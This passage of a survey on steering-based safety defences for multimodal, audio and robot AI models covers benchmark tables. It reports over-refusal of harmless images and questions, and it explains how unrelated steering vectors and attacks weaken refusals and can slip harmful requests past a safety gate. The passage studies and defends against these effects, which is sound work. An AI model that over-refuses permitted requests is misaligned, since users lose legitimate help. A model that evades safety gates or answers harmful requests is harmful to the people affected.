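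On VQA-v2, suppressing refusal in Qwen3-VL cut abstentions by 23 points and raised correct answers by 18. On POPE, abstentions fell by 55 points, but correct answers rose by 27 and wrong ones by 30. (The POPE row adds up to 102, so at least one figure is slightly off.) POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, so the answers that replaced abstentions were about as accurate as guesses. The study's claim that models can see the answer and still refuse to give it fits the VQA-v2 results much better than Qwen3-VL's POPE results. The paper also doesn't describe a control with a random vector.

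Strengthening the refusal direction increased abstentions in every row, mostly by replacing correct answers. A defence that pushes hidden states towards refusal could also make a model abstain on harmless questions. How likely this is depends on whether "I can't tell" and "I won't help" share a direction, which the study didn't test. The risk is more obvious with CoCA, which would also amplify any general reluctance to answer.

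Models can also refuse harmless questions because of an unrelated picture. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 2.0% of harmless text questions when they had no picture and 25.4% when they were paired with an unrelated harmful picture. A vector that makes the model more sensitive to harmful pictures is likely to raise the second rate.

MARS shows another way that a defence can reduce a model's use of the image. The table gives percentages without MARS, then with it. MMMU is a set of exam questions with images.

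| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy | Unsafe videos refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 43.3 | 0.1 / 1.3 | 39.8 / 39.8 | Not tested |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 / 68.1 | 0.1 / 7.3 | 50.1 / 50.1 | 28.8 / 69.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 / 70.4 | 0.5 / 10.3 | 51.3 / 51.4 | 4.7 / 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 / 78.5 | 0.1 / 2.2 | 50.8 / 50.8 | 28.8 / 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 / 51.1 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 50.8 / 38.2 | 26.2 / 78.2 |

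Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its MMMU score, although it refused almost no safe photographs. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the loss to "modest over-refusal", but anyone who tested only on ordinary photographs would have missed it.

The best way to detect this failure is to ask the same questions with and without the defence and count correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers separately. A search for "I'm sorry" will miss abstentions such as "Not visible", so the search list should also include phrases that express uncertainty.

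One simple way to reduce refusals of safe images is to subtract the average effect of a neutral image before deciding whether to steer. When MARS was applied to Molmo2, this step cut the refusal rate on safe images from 99.2% to 7.3%, and eight plain coloured images were enough to get similar results. A gate that leaves harmless requests alone also helps. Suppressing the refusal direction for every request would weaken refusals of harmful requests as well.

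### Steering for another purpose can weaken refusals

Operators also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as getting output in a fixed format. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found that such steering can make a model less safe even when all the data used to build the steering vector is harmless. They tested three text-only models on 400 harmful requests.

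A steering vector meant to reduce needless refusals raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, while refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to zero. A vector for JSON raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON outputs from 61% to 74%, but its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 11.5%. Existing automated attacks also succeeded more often against the steered models.

The proposed cause is that steering changes the opening of the answer. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens, where refusals normally begin. An answer that has to start as structured data is less likely to start with an apology. The vectors also moved the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. In the paper's plots, about 60% crossed the boundary between the two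 groups, but the percentage is weak evidence because the researchers drew that boundary on a t-SNE projection.

The effect of an added vector on a defence like SafeSteer depends on which part of the defence uses the hidden state. If **u** is the probe's direction and the operator adds a vector **a** to the final layer, every candidate's score shifts by the same amount, **u**·**a**, so resampling from a given candidate set doesn't change. The gate is more vulnerable because it compares one score with a fixed threshold. If **u**·**a** is negative, some harmful requests will no longer trigger the gate. The added vector can also push refusals out of the candidate set, so resampling can't select them. Vectors added at earlier layers have less predictable effects because later layers transform them.

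After a supposedly unrelated change, an operator would notice interference as a drop in gate alarms or refusals on a fixed set of harmful requests. The most dependable remedy is to refit the probe and alignment vector with the other steering switched on, then repeat the safety tests. Xiong and colleagues tried including harmful prompts in the data used to build the helpfulness vector. They report that this reduced the damage and kept the benefit, but they call the experiment preliminary. A service that requires JSON should define a valid JSON refusal so that the model can decline without breaking the format.

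### Larger models, longer answers and reasoning

Most published tests use fixed sets of attacks, so their results are optimistic for a public service, where attackers can adapt to the defence.

The models tested are also mostly small and open. Zeng and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Yin and colleagues used 2 to 13 billion, and *GuardAlign* used 7 to 13 billion. Li and colleagues went up to 32 billion and found that greater size didn't solve the problem. With a neutral question, Qwen3-VL refused 56.3% of harmful pictures at 2 billion parameters, 89.2% at 8 billion and 88.7% at 32 billion. The 32-billion model also had fewer text safety neurons than the 8-billion one (73 compared with 92). Larger models may therefore still need a defence, but these results don't show how well steering would work on them or on the much stronger closed models now in use.

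Another gap is that neither study can show whether a long answer stays safe. SafeSteer uses 128-token answers, and Yin and colleagues search for refusals at the start of the answer.

Researchers have tested reasoning models more directly, and the results are worrying. Ghosal and colleagues, in their work on SafeThink, compared R1-Onevision with Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from. Attacks from HADES succeeded 19.13% of the time on the original and 69.07% on the reasoning version. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast between two versions of Qwen3.5-9B:

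| Harmful request | Standard version refused (%) | Thinking version refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| Words in an image, neutral question | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Picture, neutral question | 93.4 | 50.8 |

A text-only safety test would have shown almost no difference between the two. Ghosal and colleagues think safe behaviour remains after reasoning training but becomes much less likely under attack.

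On LlamaV-o1, SafeThink's corrections cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 63.33% to 5.74%, while accuracy on MathVista, a visual mathematics test, fell only from 65.20% to 65.00%. SafeThink needs to correct only the first few reasoning steps, but SafeSteer protects just five or ten tokens, which might cover only the first few words. A builder therefore can't assume that SafeSteer's settings will work for reasoning models.

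### Video, audio and tools

MARS transferred well to video on three of the four models that D'Incà and colleagues tested, but not on InternVL3.5. On that model, MARS raised refusals of unsafe images from 11.2% to 70.4%, but refusals of unsafe videos only from 4.7% to 11.9%. The paper describes this as a relative gain of 2.5 times, consistent with the other models, but the model still failed to refuse 88% of the unsafe videos. SASA, a rival method trained on multimodal safety data, reached 76.9%. Good results on images therefore don't guarantee good results on video. D'Incà and colleagues don't report how often MARS refused harmless videos, so an operator would have to measure refusals of both unsafe and harmless videos.

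In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) first tried to build steering vectors from speech. Both vectors made attacks on Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio succeed more often. They conclude that harmful and harmless speech lie too far apart inside the model for such steering to work.

One of the two vectors may have failed simply because it has the wrong sign. It points from harmful speech to harmless speech, so adding it, as the method does, should make a harmful request look harmless. The other vector points from harmful requests that the model answered to those it refused. It has the right sign and still failed, so its failure is better evidence against using speech.

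SARSteer builds its vector from written refusals instead, then removes the part that overlaps with the main directions of variation in harmless speech. Lin and colleagues report that the model refuses harmful speech more often without becoming less helpful. The method still depends on the model's text safety, so weak text safety could limit it too.

Their tests of safety prompts on Qwen2-Audio also show that over-refusal can easily go unnoticed. They rewrote each harmful spoken question as a similar harmless one, for example by replacing a fake bank statement with an official one.

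| Defence | Harmful questions refused (%) | Similar harmless questions refused (%) | Ordinary audio requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 21.6 | 1.23 |
| AdaShield prompt | 75.6 | 36.0 | 2.78 |
| FSD prompt | 90.0 | 63.6 | 2.64 |

The FSD prompt appears to have almost no downside on ordinary requests, but it nearly triples refusals on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Audio defences therefore need the same kind of matched test as image defences.

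Tool use changes when the model receives information. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) studied models that use tools on an image while reasoning, and found that explicit tool use lowered attack success by around 30% compared with answering directly. The paper recommends testing the whole pipeline rather than assuming tools make a model safe.

A tool can also return a new image after the answer has begun. SafeSteer's gate classifies the input after the prefill, so it would miss anything harmful that appears only in a later result. Running the gate again after each tool result is a sensible precaution, and logging every classification would show whether it had checked all the images.

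*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) proposes SAFE-Dict, a guard for models that control robots. It checks the model's combined internal representation of its inputs and intervenes before the robot acts, without retraining the model. SafeSteer's refusals rely on words such as "I'm sorry", which would not stop a robot arm from moving. A defence for robots needs a safe physical action to fall back on, and stopping may not always be safe.
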